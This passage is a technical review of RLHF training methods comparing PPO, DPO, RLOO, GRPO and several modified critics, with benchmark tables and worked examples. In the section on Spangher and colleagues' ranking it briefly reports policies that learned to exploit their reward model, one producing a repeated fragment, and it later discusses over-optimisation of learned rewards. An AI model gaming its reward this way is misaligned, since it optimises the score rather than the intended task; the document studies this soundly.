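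The sparse reward is a likely reason for the difference. If 1% of programs are correct, more than half of all batches of 64 contain no correct program, compared with about one in 170 batches of 512. The policy has no success to learn from in those batches. A learned reward model gives every response its own score, so even a small batch contains many useful comparisons. The dialogue result is weaker evidence than the programming results because a second reward model may share the first one's errors and miss differences that people would notice.

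The choice between PPO and DPO affected the dialogue score more than the three changes did. DPO reached 0.611, and an iterative version, in which a reward model labelled the model's own new responses, reached 0.678. When GPT-4 judged the responses, PPO beat DPO in 42% of comparisons and lost in 30%, with ties in the rest. Against the iterative version, PPO won 36% and lost 28%.

Xu and colleagues trace DPO's weakness to responses that the comparisons do not cover. Suppose the data contain one comparison, in which y₁ beats y₂, and the reference model never writes a third response, y₃. A policy that never writes y₂ minimises DPO's loss, even if it writes y₃ 90% of the time. PPO's KL penalty prevents this, because any probability on y₃ would make the divergence infinite.

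The starting model also affected the final model's helpfulness. On SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, PPO starting from a general SFT model produced 99.5% safe responses and a helpfulness score of 1.69. With additional supervised training on the dataset's safe responses before PPO, 99.6% of responses were safe and the helpfulness score rose to 4.47. These scores also come from evaluation models that were not used in training.

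### Better reward models and better comparisons

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) started every run from Tülu 2 13B, an open SFT model based on Llama 2, and varied the comparisons, the algorithm and the reward model. It tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

The reward models had 13 or 70 billion parameters and were trained either on UltraFeedback alone or on a larger mixture of datasets. Each was then used for PPO. RewardBench measures how often a reward model picks the better of two responses. The best-of-n column gives the improvement over the SFT model from sampling n of its responses and keeping the one the reward model scores highest.

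| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-n gain | School mathematics after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The reward model with the best RewardBench score produced the worst policy on average. Enlarging the UltraFeedback reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters nearly doubled the best-of-n gain and raised the mathematics score by five points, but the average score after PPO rose by only 0.6. A high score on a reward model test is therefore a poor predictor of how well the policy will perform.

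Two differences may explain why these results seem to contradict Gao and colleagues, whose larger proxies led to much better policies. Their curves separate mainly at large divergences, where weaker proxies fail. If Ivison and colleagues' policies stayed close to the SFT model, Gao and colleagues' formula would predict little benefit from a better reward model. The measurements also differ, since a gold reward model's scores reflect any change in style it was trained to reward, which a test of factual knowledge does not measure.

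The choice of preference comparisons had a much larger effect. With 13-billion-parameter reward models, PPO's average score ranged from 55.9 with Chatbot Arena conversations to 62.2 with UltraFeedback, compared with 56.8 for the SFT model. Training on Chatbot Arena lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 79.4, apparently because its volunteers often preferred more toxic responses. In Ivison and colleagues' DPO tests, datasets with separate ratings for aspects such as helpfulness did better than those with a single overall judgement.

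Replacing DPO with PPO on the same data raised the average score by only 0.7 points. PPO scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. PPO-trained models were also much more likely to work through mathematics problems step by step, which may explain the gain in reasoning. Choosing training prompts more similar to the test questions helped when mathematics was the only goal, but barely affected the overall average.

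### PPO-max and its human ratings

PPO-max combines the techniques that worked best in Zheng and colleagues' tests: normalised and clipped scores, a KL penalty, a critic initialised from the reward model and then warmed up, and clipping of both the critic's loss and the gradient. It also keeps only a small store of sampled responses, so the policy does not train on old ones for long, and adds a next-word prediction loss on pretraining text to the policy's objective.

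Training remained stable for 10,000 steps. People then compared responses from the English PPO-max model with those from its SFT model on prompts neither had seen in training. On harmlessness prompts, they preferred PPO-max 62% of the time and the SFT model 5% of the time, with ties in the remaining third. On helpfulness prompts, they preferred PPO-max 44% of the time and the SFT model 30%. When ties are excluded, PPO-max won 93% of the harmlessness comparisons and 59% of the helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4's judgements were similar, with more ties on the harmlessness prompts. In a separate harmlessness comparison with ChatGPT, also judged by GPT-4, training reduced the model's losses from 45% to 24% in English and from 37% to 29% in Chinese.

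The ratings show that a stable PPO run can produce a model people prefer, especially in how it handles harmful requests. But nobody rated PPO-max against simpler PPO with a KL penalty or against unmodified PPO stopped early, so the ratings do not show whether its particular combination of techniques improves the responses or just makes a good run easier to obtain.

### Loss of general ability

Training can make a policy's responses more appealing to labelers while making the policy worse at tasks that the reward model does not measure. Zheng and colleagues tested their Chinese models on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects, and found lower scores after PPO than after supervised fine-tuning. Adding the next-word loss reduced the decline, as it had for InstructGPT.

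This variant, PPO-ptx, maximises

PPO's clipped objective + c · E[ log π(x) ],

where x is text from the pretraining data and the coefficient c sets how much the second term counts. Each update then also raises the probability of ordinary text, which pulls the policy back when training on the score would make it forget something that the text requires.

The KL penalty offers less protection of this kind because it measures the divergence only on responses to the training prompts. If the prompts are all requests for advice, the policy's predictions for a chemistry textbook can change without penalty. The next-word loss covers such text directly, but it requires suitable pretraining data and extra computation. Xu and colleagues left it out because they had too little data.

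Zheng and colleagues describe PPO-max as including this loss, but their C-Eval comparison lists PPO-max and PPO-ptx as separate models, so it is unclear whether the model that people rated was trained with the loss.

Some PPO runs lose little general ability without the next-word loss. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments with five preference datasets, every run kept its factual knowledge score within one point of the SFT model's 55.4 and slightly improved its coding score. Çağatan and colleagues' clipped, critic-free run lost about seven points on knowledge and reasoning tests. The studies differ in the policy's divergence, the prompts and the quality of the comparisons, so the safest course is to test general abilities after each run and add the next-word loss if they have declined.

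## What the learned critic adds over methods without one

Training PPO's critic takes as much memory as training a policy of the same size, and many of PPO's extra settings exist because the critic's predictions are unreliable. Critic-free methods avoid both problems by computing a baseline directly from sampled rewards. How much they lose without a critic depends on how accurate it would have been and how long the responses are.

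### What a critic offers and what it costs

Most critic-free methods give every token in a response the same advantage. This does not bias the policy gradient, because a token that improves responses appears more often in high-scoring ones and so still gets a higher average advantage than a worse token. But tokens that made no difference to a response's score also get credit or blame for it, and averaging out this noise takes many samples.

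An accurate critic can remove some of the noise. In the earlier example, the first token of a solution determined whether it used a method that succeeds 90% of the time or one that succeeds 10% of the time. If the policy picks the better method, a baseline of 0.5, the average for the prompt, gives every later token an advantage of 0.5 or −0.5, so the average squared advantage is 0.25. An exact critic predicts 0.9 after the first token, so later tokens no longer get credit for that choice, and the average squared advantage falls to 0.09.

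A critic also lets PPO learn from one response per prompt, whereas methods that compare responses need at least two. This is useful when responses take a lot of compute to generate, as in long agent tasks. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with PPO on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. The policy averaged 37.4% on seven tests when PPO sampled one response per prompt, and 37.5% when it sampled eight.

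The main drawback of a critic is the memory it needs. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, put this at 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter critic and its optimiser, or 16 bytes per parameter. The critic also has to process every response once to make its predictions and again to update its weights. Its starting weights, learning rate, warm-up, clipping range and λ all have to be chosen too, and a bad choice can make the policy worse.

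### Baselines from sampled rewards

Three critic-free methods differ mainly in what they subtract from a response's reward.

- **RLOO** (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several responses to a prompt and subtracts from each reward the mean reward of the others.
- **GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation) subtracts the mean reward of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation.
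- **ReMax**, which Ziniu Li and colleagues proposed in 2023, subtracts the reward of a greedy response, in which the policy always picks its most probable token.

Suppose four sampled responses score 3, 1, 0 and 0, and the greedy response scores 0.5.

| Score | RLOO baseline | RLOO advantage | ReMax advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 2.5 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
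| 0 | 1.33 | −1.33 | −0.5 | −0.82 |
| 0 | 1.33 | −1.33 | −0.5 | −0.82 |

RLOO and ReMax leave the average gradient unchanged because their baselines exclude the response's own reward. GRPO's baseline includes it, which Kazemnejad and colleagues describe as a source of bias. Subtracting the mean reward of all k responses is harmless by itself, because it only multiplies each RLOO advantage by (k − 1)/k, here 3/4. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, since it changes how much each prompt counts.

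The RLOO baseline is noisy because it averages the rewards of only a few samples. If the rewards for a prompt have variance σ², RLOO's advantages with k responses have variance σ² · k/(k − 1), which is 2σ² for two responses and 1.33σ² for four. A critic that predicted the prompt's exact average reward would reduce this to σ² at the first token. With four or more responses, that is a small improvement, so a critic is worth training only if it also tracks how the expected reward changes as the response develops.

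### Comparisons with learned reward models

Ahmadian and colleagues' *Back to Basics* is the best-known test of whether RLHF needs a critic. They trained Pythia 6.9B on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, and Llama 7B on the dialogues only. The table gives the policies' win rates against reference responses from the datasets, as judged by GPT-4.

| Method | Critic | Responses per prompt | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
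|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 1 | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Policy gradient, λ = 1, no clipping | Yes, as baseline only | 1 | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE with a moving average of rewards | No | 1 | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO | No | 2 | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO | No | 4 | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

RLOO with four responses beat PPO by 10 to 32 points, but removing the critic accounts for little of that lead. On the Llama dialogues, simplifying PPO while keeping its critic as a baseline accounts for 20 of the 32 points. Replacing the critic with a moving average adds three points, and comparing several responses to the same prompt adds another seven to nine. On summaries, the moving average did only 0.3 points better than the critic. The study is therefore stronger evidence against PPO's usual settings than against critics in general, but it also shows that this critic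 did no better than a single moving average.

Ahmadian and colleagues explain this as they explain their result about λ, by arguing that a fine-tuned language model needs less variance reduction than a game-playing program that starts from random parameters. They conclude that one can treat the whole response as a single action, which leaves no partial responses for a critic to evaluate. Their results support this for short responses, since a critic can add little when responses average 17 tokens, as their dialogue responses do.

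PPO also ranked below simpler methods in a later and broader test. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared 17 algorithms at Google in more than 3,500 training runs. They trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models on the same two tasks, using a learned reward model of the same size. A 7-billion-parameter model judged their outputs against the SFT model's on 200 prompts.

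| Method | Critic | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 58% | 59% |
| Actor-critic, without PPO's clip | Yes | 56% | 59% |
| REINFORCE | No | 64% | 67% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | No | 69% | 69% |
| GRPO | No | 75% | 68% |

With 200 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the order of methods with similar win rates is uncertain. The gap between the two methods with a critic and the best ones without is probably real, though. The judge's errors are a bigger concern. Spangher and colleagues estimate that it picks the better response 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, a policy that always wrote the better response would win 70% of comparisons on average. GRPO's 75% is therefore either luck or a sign that the judge shares some preferences with the reward model used in training. Some policies had also learned to exploit the reward model,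 and one summary consisted of the fragment "increa" repeated to the end.

The search over settings also did little to tune the critic. Spangher and colleagues tried three learning rates, three KL coefficients and three values of one further setting for each algorithm. For GRPO that setting was the number of responses per prompt, which directly affects the quality of its baseline. For PPO it was the sampling temperature, and the search left out λ, the critic's learning rate and the warm-up. The results are a fair guide to how PPO performs with modest tuning, but PPO might have done better with a better critic. DVPO, whose critic learns from preference data in advance, outscored the critic-free methods in its own study.

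### Checking critics against repeated sampling

A language model can restart from any partial response, so researchers can measure the true value of that response by averaging the rewards of many sampled continuations. Kazemnejad and colleagues did this for DeepSeekMath 7B on the MATH problems, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, sampling 256 continuations from each reasoning step. By the end of training, about 65% of the critic's predictions were within 0.05 of the measured value. Many of the others were badly wrong, either high for partial solutions that almost never succeeded or low for ones that almost always did.

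Kazemnejad and colleagues also let the policy write five next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the best one. For most of training, it did so about one time in five, the rate expected from random guessing. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution. They suspect that the critic partly memorises how hard each training problem is, which helps at the start of a solution but not after different solutions to the same problem have diverged.

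Yet the critic's explained variance, the usual measure of how well a critic is trained, was high, at 0.7 to 0.9. This is probably because a critic can predict most of the variation in rewards just by telling easy problems from hard ones.

VinePPO replaces the critic with nine sampled continuations from the start of each step and gives all tokens in a step the same advantage. It outperformed PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models tested, on MATH and on the easier GSM8K. PPO and VinePPO shared all other settings, so the difference must come from the value estimates. Each iteration took up to twice as long with the 7-billion-parameter model, but VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer steps and about two thirds of the time. Better value estimates can therefore improve the policy, even if ordinary critics do not provide them.

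Wang and colleagues' measurements, described earlier, are just as discouraging. PPO's critic predicted the direction of value changes no better than chance, and its accuracy fell from 50.34% to 45.91% during training. Measurement noise causes some of the apparent errors but is not the main problem. With 128 continuations at each point, the measured change has a standard error of about 0.06 when the chance of success is near one half, so small changes often appear to go in the wrong direction. But in a separate test with a fixed policy, an ordinary critic was right only 51.2% of the time even when the measured change exceeded one standard error.

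Shan and colleagues obtained somewhat better results from an ordinary critic on mathematics. It identified the best of two continuations 60.4% of the time, the best of four 38.8% of the time and the best of eight 20.4% of the time, compared with 50%, 25% and 12.5% by chance. They also trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the results of one frozen policy, with ten random seeds for each size. The average error was about the same at every size and varied widely between seeds.

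These weak predictions would explain another result from Wang and colleagues, who also tested SPPO. Its critic predicts only the chance of solving the prompt, and SPPO subtracts that one number at every token. With eight responses per prompt, SPPO averaged 35.6% on Qwen3-4B-Base and 38.0% on Qwen3-8B-Base, slightly above PPO's 34.6% and 37.5%, so the predictions that PPO's critic made within the response added no measurable benefit.

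### A critic that adds up changes

Wang and colleagues argue that an ordinary critic fails because it predicts each value separately, although neighbouring values are closely related. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the value V of a partial response is the probability of success. By Bayes' rule, adding a token changes the log-odds of success by

log-odds after − log-odds before = log [ P(token | success) / P(token | failure) ].

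The two probabilities on the right are how often the policy writes the token at that point in responses that eventually succeed and in ones that eventually fail. Suppose the chance of success is 0.5 and the next token is three times as common in successful responses as in failed ones. The odds of success rise from 1 to 3, and the chance rises to 0.75. If the token after that is half as common, the odds fall to 1.5 and the chance to 0.6.

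Their method, Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO), builds this sum into the critic. The network outputs a number f at each position, and the prediction is

V(sₜ) = σ( f(s₁) + f(s₂) + … + f(sₜ) ).

The training target is still the final outcome R, but the loss is cross-entropy, −R log V − (1 − R) log(1 − V), instead of squared error. The gradient for the output at one position is the sum of V − R over that position and all later ones, divided by the response length. Training therefore adjusts each output using the errors in all the predictions that include it. TPPO needs no extra responses or labels and leaves GAE and the policy update unchanged.

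With eight responses per prompt, TPPO averaged 41.6% on Qwen3-4B-Base (7.0 points above PPO and 6.2 above GRPO) and 45.9% on Qwen3-8B-Base (8.4 points above PPO and 7.4 above GRPO). With one response per prompt, its lead over PPO on Qwen3-8B-Base was 7.5 points. On Llama 3.2 3B, TPPO scored 19.9%, against 16.3% for PPO and 19.0% for GRPO, so its advantage there was mostly over a weak PPO baseline. On coding tasks with Qwen3.5-9B, TPPO beat PPO by an average of 7.0 points. The largest gap was 15.5 points, on LiveCodeBench. More than half of that gap came from TPPO improving on the starting model, and the rest came from PPO making that model worse.

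### What explains TPPO's gains

The fixed-policy test is only weak evidence that the policy improves because the critic tracks changes in value, as the method's name suggests. All three critics in the test learned from the same policy.

| Critic | Direction correct, all changes | Direction correct, changes above one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, squared error | 50.5% | 51.2% |
| Ordinary, cross-entropy | 50.7% | 51.1% |
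| TPPO, cross-entropy | 52.7% | 53.9% |

An improvement of two or three points over an ordinary critic with the same loss is unlikely by itself to produce an eight-point gain on mathematics tests. The main experiments also used λ = 1, where the critic is only a baseline, so better tracking can help only by reducing noise.

The gap in directional accuracy was larger during training, at 3.9 to 6.8 points after the first checkpoint. Wang and colleagues also compared the sign of each advantage with that of a reference advantage, the reward minus the success rate of the 128 sampled continuations. TPPO's advantages had the right sign 15 to 20 points more often than PPO's. If all 128 continuations end like the original response, the reference advantage is exactly zero, and a critic can match it only by predicting exactly 0 or 1. PPO's policy seems to have produced more such responses, which probably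 explains much of this second gap. The table shows how often the measured success rate changed from one point to the next.

| Training step | Success rate changed, PPO | Success rate changed, TPPO | Difference (points) | TPPO's lead in correct signs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67.5% | 69.4% | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 58.7% | 72.5% | 13.8 | 15.3 |
| 300 | 53.4% | 68.2% | 14.8 | 16.6 |
| 400 | 47.5% | 67.3% | 19.8 | 19.9 |
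| 500 | 48.6% | 67.6% | 18.9 | 19.4 |

The last two columns nearly match at every checkpoint, so the lead in correct signs reflects how often the outcome was still open more than how good the critics were.

TPPO's cross-entropy loss and the limited range of its predictions explain part of its improvement over PPO. An ordinary critic can predict 1.1 for a response that earns 1, which gives every token of a correct answer a negative advantage. TPPO's predictions always lie between 0 and 1. When Wang and colleagues gave an ordinary critic the same range and loss, the policy did better than PPO's but still did worse than TPPO's.

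TPPO with squared error did far worse than either, probably because this loss hardly corrects confident mistakes. If the critic predicts a 0.99 probability of success and the response fails, the gradient with respect to the log-odds is 0.99 for cross-entropy but only 2 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.02 for squared error. In TPPO, such a mistake also carries over to every later prediction.

The rest of the gain does seem to come from adding up the outputs, but possibly because this makes the baseline smooth. In Wang and colleagues' published statistics, the first output averages −0.027 and hardly varies, so the critic starts at about 0.49 for every prompt. Later outputs have a standard deviation of 0.002, which changes the prediction by at most about 0.0005 per token. At that rate, the prediction needs some 1,100 tokens to fall from 0.5 to 0.1. If these figures are typical, the critic cannot react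 to a single false statement, but it can follow a gradual trend without the jumps of an ordinary critic. That would fit the smaller gradients and the slower loss of variety in the policy's choices that the researchers observed with TPPO. It would also fit their finding that TPPO's values had a lower average error at every measured position on AIME problems, despite low directional accuracy.

### Critics that classify

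*Start Classifying* (2026) keeps separate predictions at each position and changes only how the critic learns them. The critic divides the range of possible returns into 101 intervals and outputs a probability for each. Its prediction is the average of the interval centres, weighted by these probabilities. PPO uses only this average, so the policy update does not change.

The training target is also a set of probabilities. The simplest target, one-hot, puts all the probability on the interval that contains the return. A two-hot target splits it between the two nearest interval centres so that their weighted average equals the return. The paper's preferred target, HL-Gauss, spreads the probability over neighbouring intervals in the shape of a normal distribution. A prediction close to the right interval then has a lower loss than a distant one.

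The experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, verifiable rewards and λ = 1. The table gives the average over five sets of competition problems.

| Critic | Accuracy per attempt | Solved in at least one of 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (DAPO) | 16.0% | 42.3% |
| Squared error | 15.9% | 38.5% |
| Two classes, success and failure | 15.5% | 45.7% |
| One-hot | 14.9% | 43.6% |
| Two-hot | 17.6% | 45.0% |
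| HL-Gauss | 18.7% | 48.1% |

The two-class critic shows that classification alone does not raise accuracy per attempt. The paper attributes HL-Gauss's success to smoother targets and better-calibrated predictions. It found that the squared-error critic became overconfident on partial solutions that were likely to fail.

However, chance may account for much of the difference. With rewards of 0 or 1 and λ = 1, every return is 0 or 1, so one-hot and two-hot targets should be almost identical. Yet their accuracies differ by 2.7 points, nearly as much as the 2.9 points by which HL-Gauss beat squared error. HL-Gauss also improved Qwen3-4B-Base from 15.3% to 17.2%, which makes a real effect more likely, but its size remains uncertain. There is stronger evidence that classifying critics preserve rare correct solutions, because all of them did clearly better than squared error when the policy had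 256 attempts.

### Critics that reason in text

Shan and colleagues suspect that a critic needs more computation than one pass through a network allows. They cite a theoretical result that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, some decision problems have value functions too complex for a transformer of fixed depth to compute in one pass. Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit. The result concerns specially constructed problems, so it does not prove that the values of ordinary mathematical solutions cannot be computed in one pass. But it predicts that larger critics will not help much without more steps, which is what they found when they tested critics of different sizes.

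Their generative critic reads a problem and a partial solution, writes an analysis, and ends with an integer from 0 to 10 for the chance of success. The program divides this by 10 to obtain the value v. The critic learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward 1 − (R − v)², where R is the observed outcome. If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (p − v)²,

which is highest when v equals p. The prompt also includes the policy's size and its recent success rate, so that the critic can adjust to the policy as it improves.

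On a test of partial solutions, training reduced the generative critic's mean squared error from 0.299 to 0.051. The critic picked the best of eight continuations 33.2% of the time, compared with 20.4% for an ordinary critic. Its mean squared error was 20% lower than the ordinary critic's on problems like those in training, and 49% lower on unfamiliar science questions from GPQA. Unlike ordinary critics, generative critics became more accurate as they grew larger.

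These gains modestly improved the policy. Trained with GenAC, the generative-critic method, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 51.9% on six mathematics tests, compared with 50.4% with VC-PPO's pretrained ordinary critic and 50.2% with GRPO. Most of the difference came from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, two small sets of problems, although GenAC's advantage also appeared in repeated runs with other seeds. Each GenAC iteration required about 2.1 times as much computation as a standard PPO iteration.

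| Study and starting model | Without a critic | Ordinary critic | Modified critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.4% (GRPO) | 34.6% | 41.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | 38.5% (GRPO) | 37.5% | 45.9% |
| *Start Classifying*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.0% (DAPO) | 15.9% | 18.7% |
| Shan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.2% (GRPO) | 50.4% | 51.9% |

The studies used different tests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. In every row, the ordinary critic and the critic-free method score within about one point of each other. TPPO, which adds almost no computation, gave the largest improvement, even though a different critic made the most accurate predictions. Accuracy on individual steps is therefore probably not the only property of a critic that affects the policy.

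### How far this carries over to learned reward models

All the comparisons of critics with repeated sampling, and all the work on the three modified critics, used verifiable rewards. When only the final answer counts, one mistake can turn a certain success into a certain failure. A reward model's score usually depends on many qualities of a response, such as its tone and level of detail, and may change more gradually as the response grows. An ordinary critic might therefore do better with a learned reward. VinePPO's method could test this, with the reward model scoring each continuation.

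TPPO is the hardest to transfer to learned reward models. Its derivation requires a reward of 0 or 1 at the end of the response, and Wang and colleagues leave other rewards to future work. The PAR reward could help, because it turns the reward model's score into the predicted probability of beating a reference response. If this probability is treated as the chance of winning a comparison, the value of a partial response is again a probability of success. The KL penalty would have to go into the loss, because penalties in the reward could push the return outside the 0 to 1 range.

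A classifying critic needs only a range wide enough to cover the returns, including penalties. Graded scores might suit it better than automatic checks, because the returns would fall in many different intervals. A generative critic can look for errors in a proof, but to predict a learned score it would have to account for the reward model's preferences and mistakes.

With learned rewards, unlike automatic checks, a more accurate critic may also lead to over-optimisation sooner, because it helps the policy raise the reward faster. Any test of these critics in RLHF would therefore have to include judgements of the final text.

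### Where PPO with a critic is still used

Spangher et al. and Shan et al. both write that PPO has fallen out of favour for language models. Shan et al. say practitioners moved towards GRPO and RLOO because an accurate critic is difficult and expensive to train.

Open training software still supports PPO with a critic. Wang and colleagues ran it in the Slime framework for mathematics and in veRL for coding, and *Start Classifying* also used veRL. Much of its recent use is in long reasoning, where VC-PPO and VAPO revived interest in the critic. ByteDance researchers developed both methods, and the company used critic pretraining and decoupled GAE to train its Seed1.5-Thinking model in 2025.

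Learned critics also suit agents, since a single attempt at a task can take many steps and sampling a group of attempts multiplies the computation. *T1* trained a critic for long terminal tasks in 2026, and *Start Classifying* tested its critics on models that use search engines and mathematical tools. For ordinary RLHF with responses of a few dozen tokens, the published comparisons favour RLOO or REINFORCE with a simple baseline.
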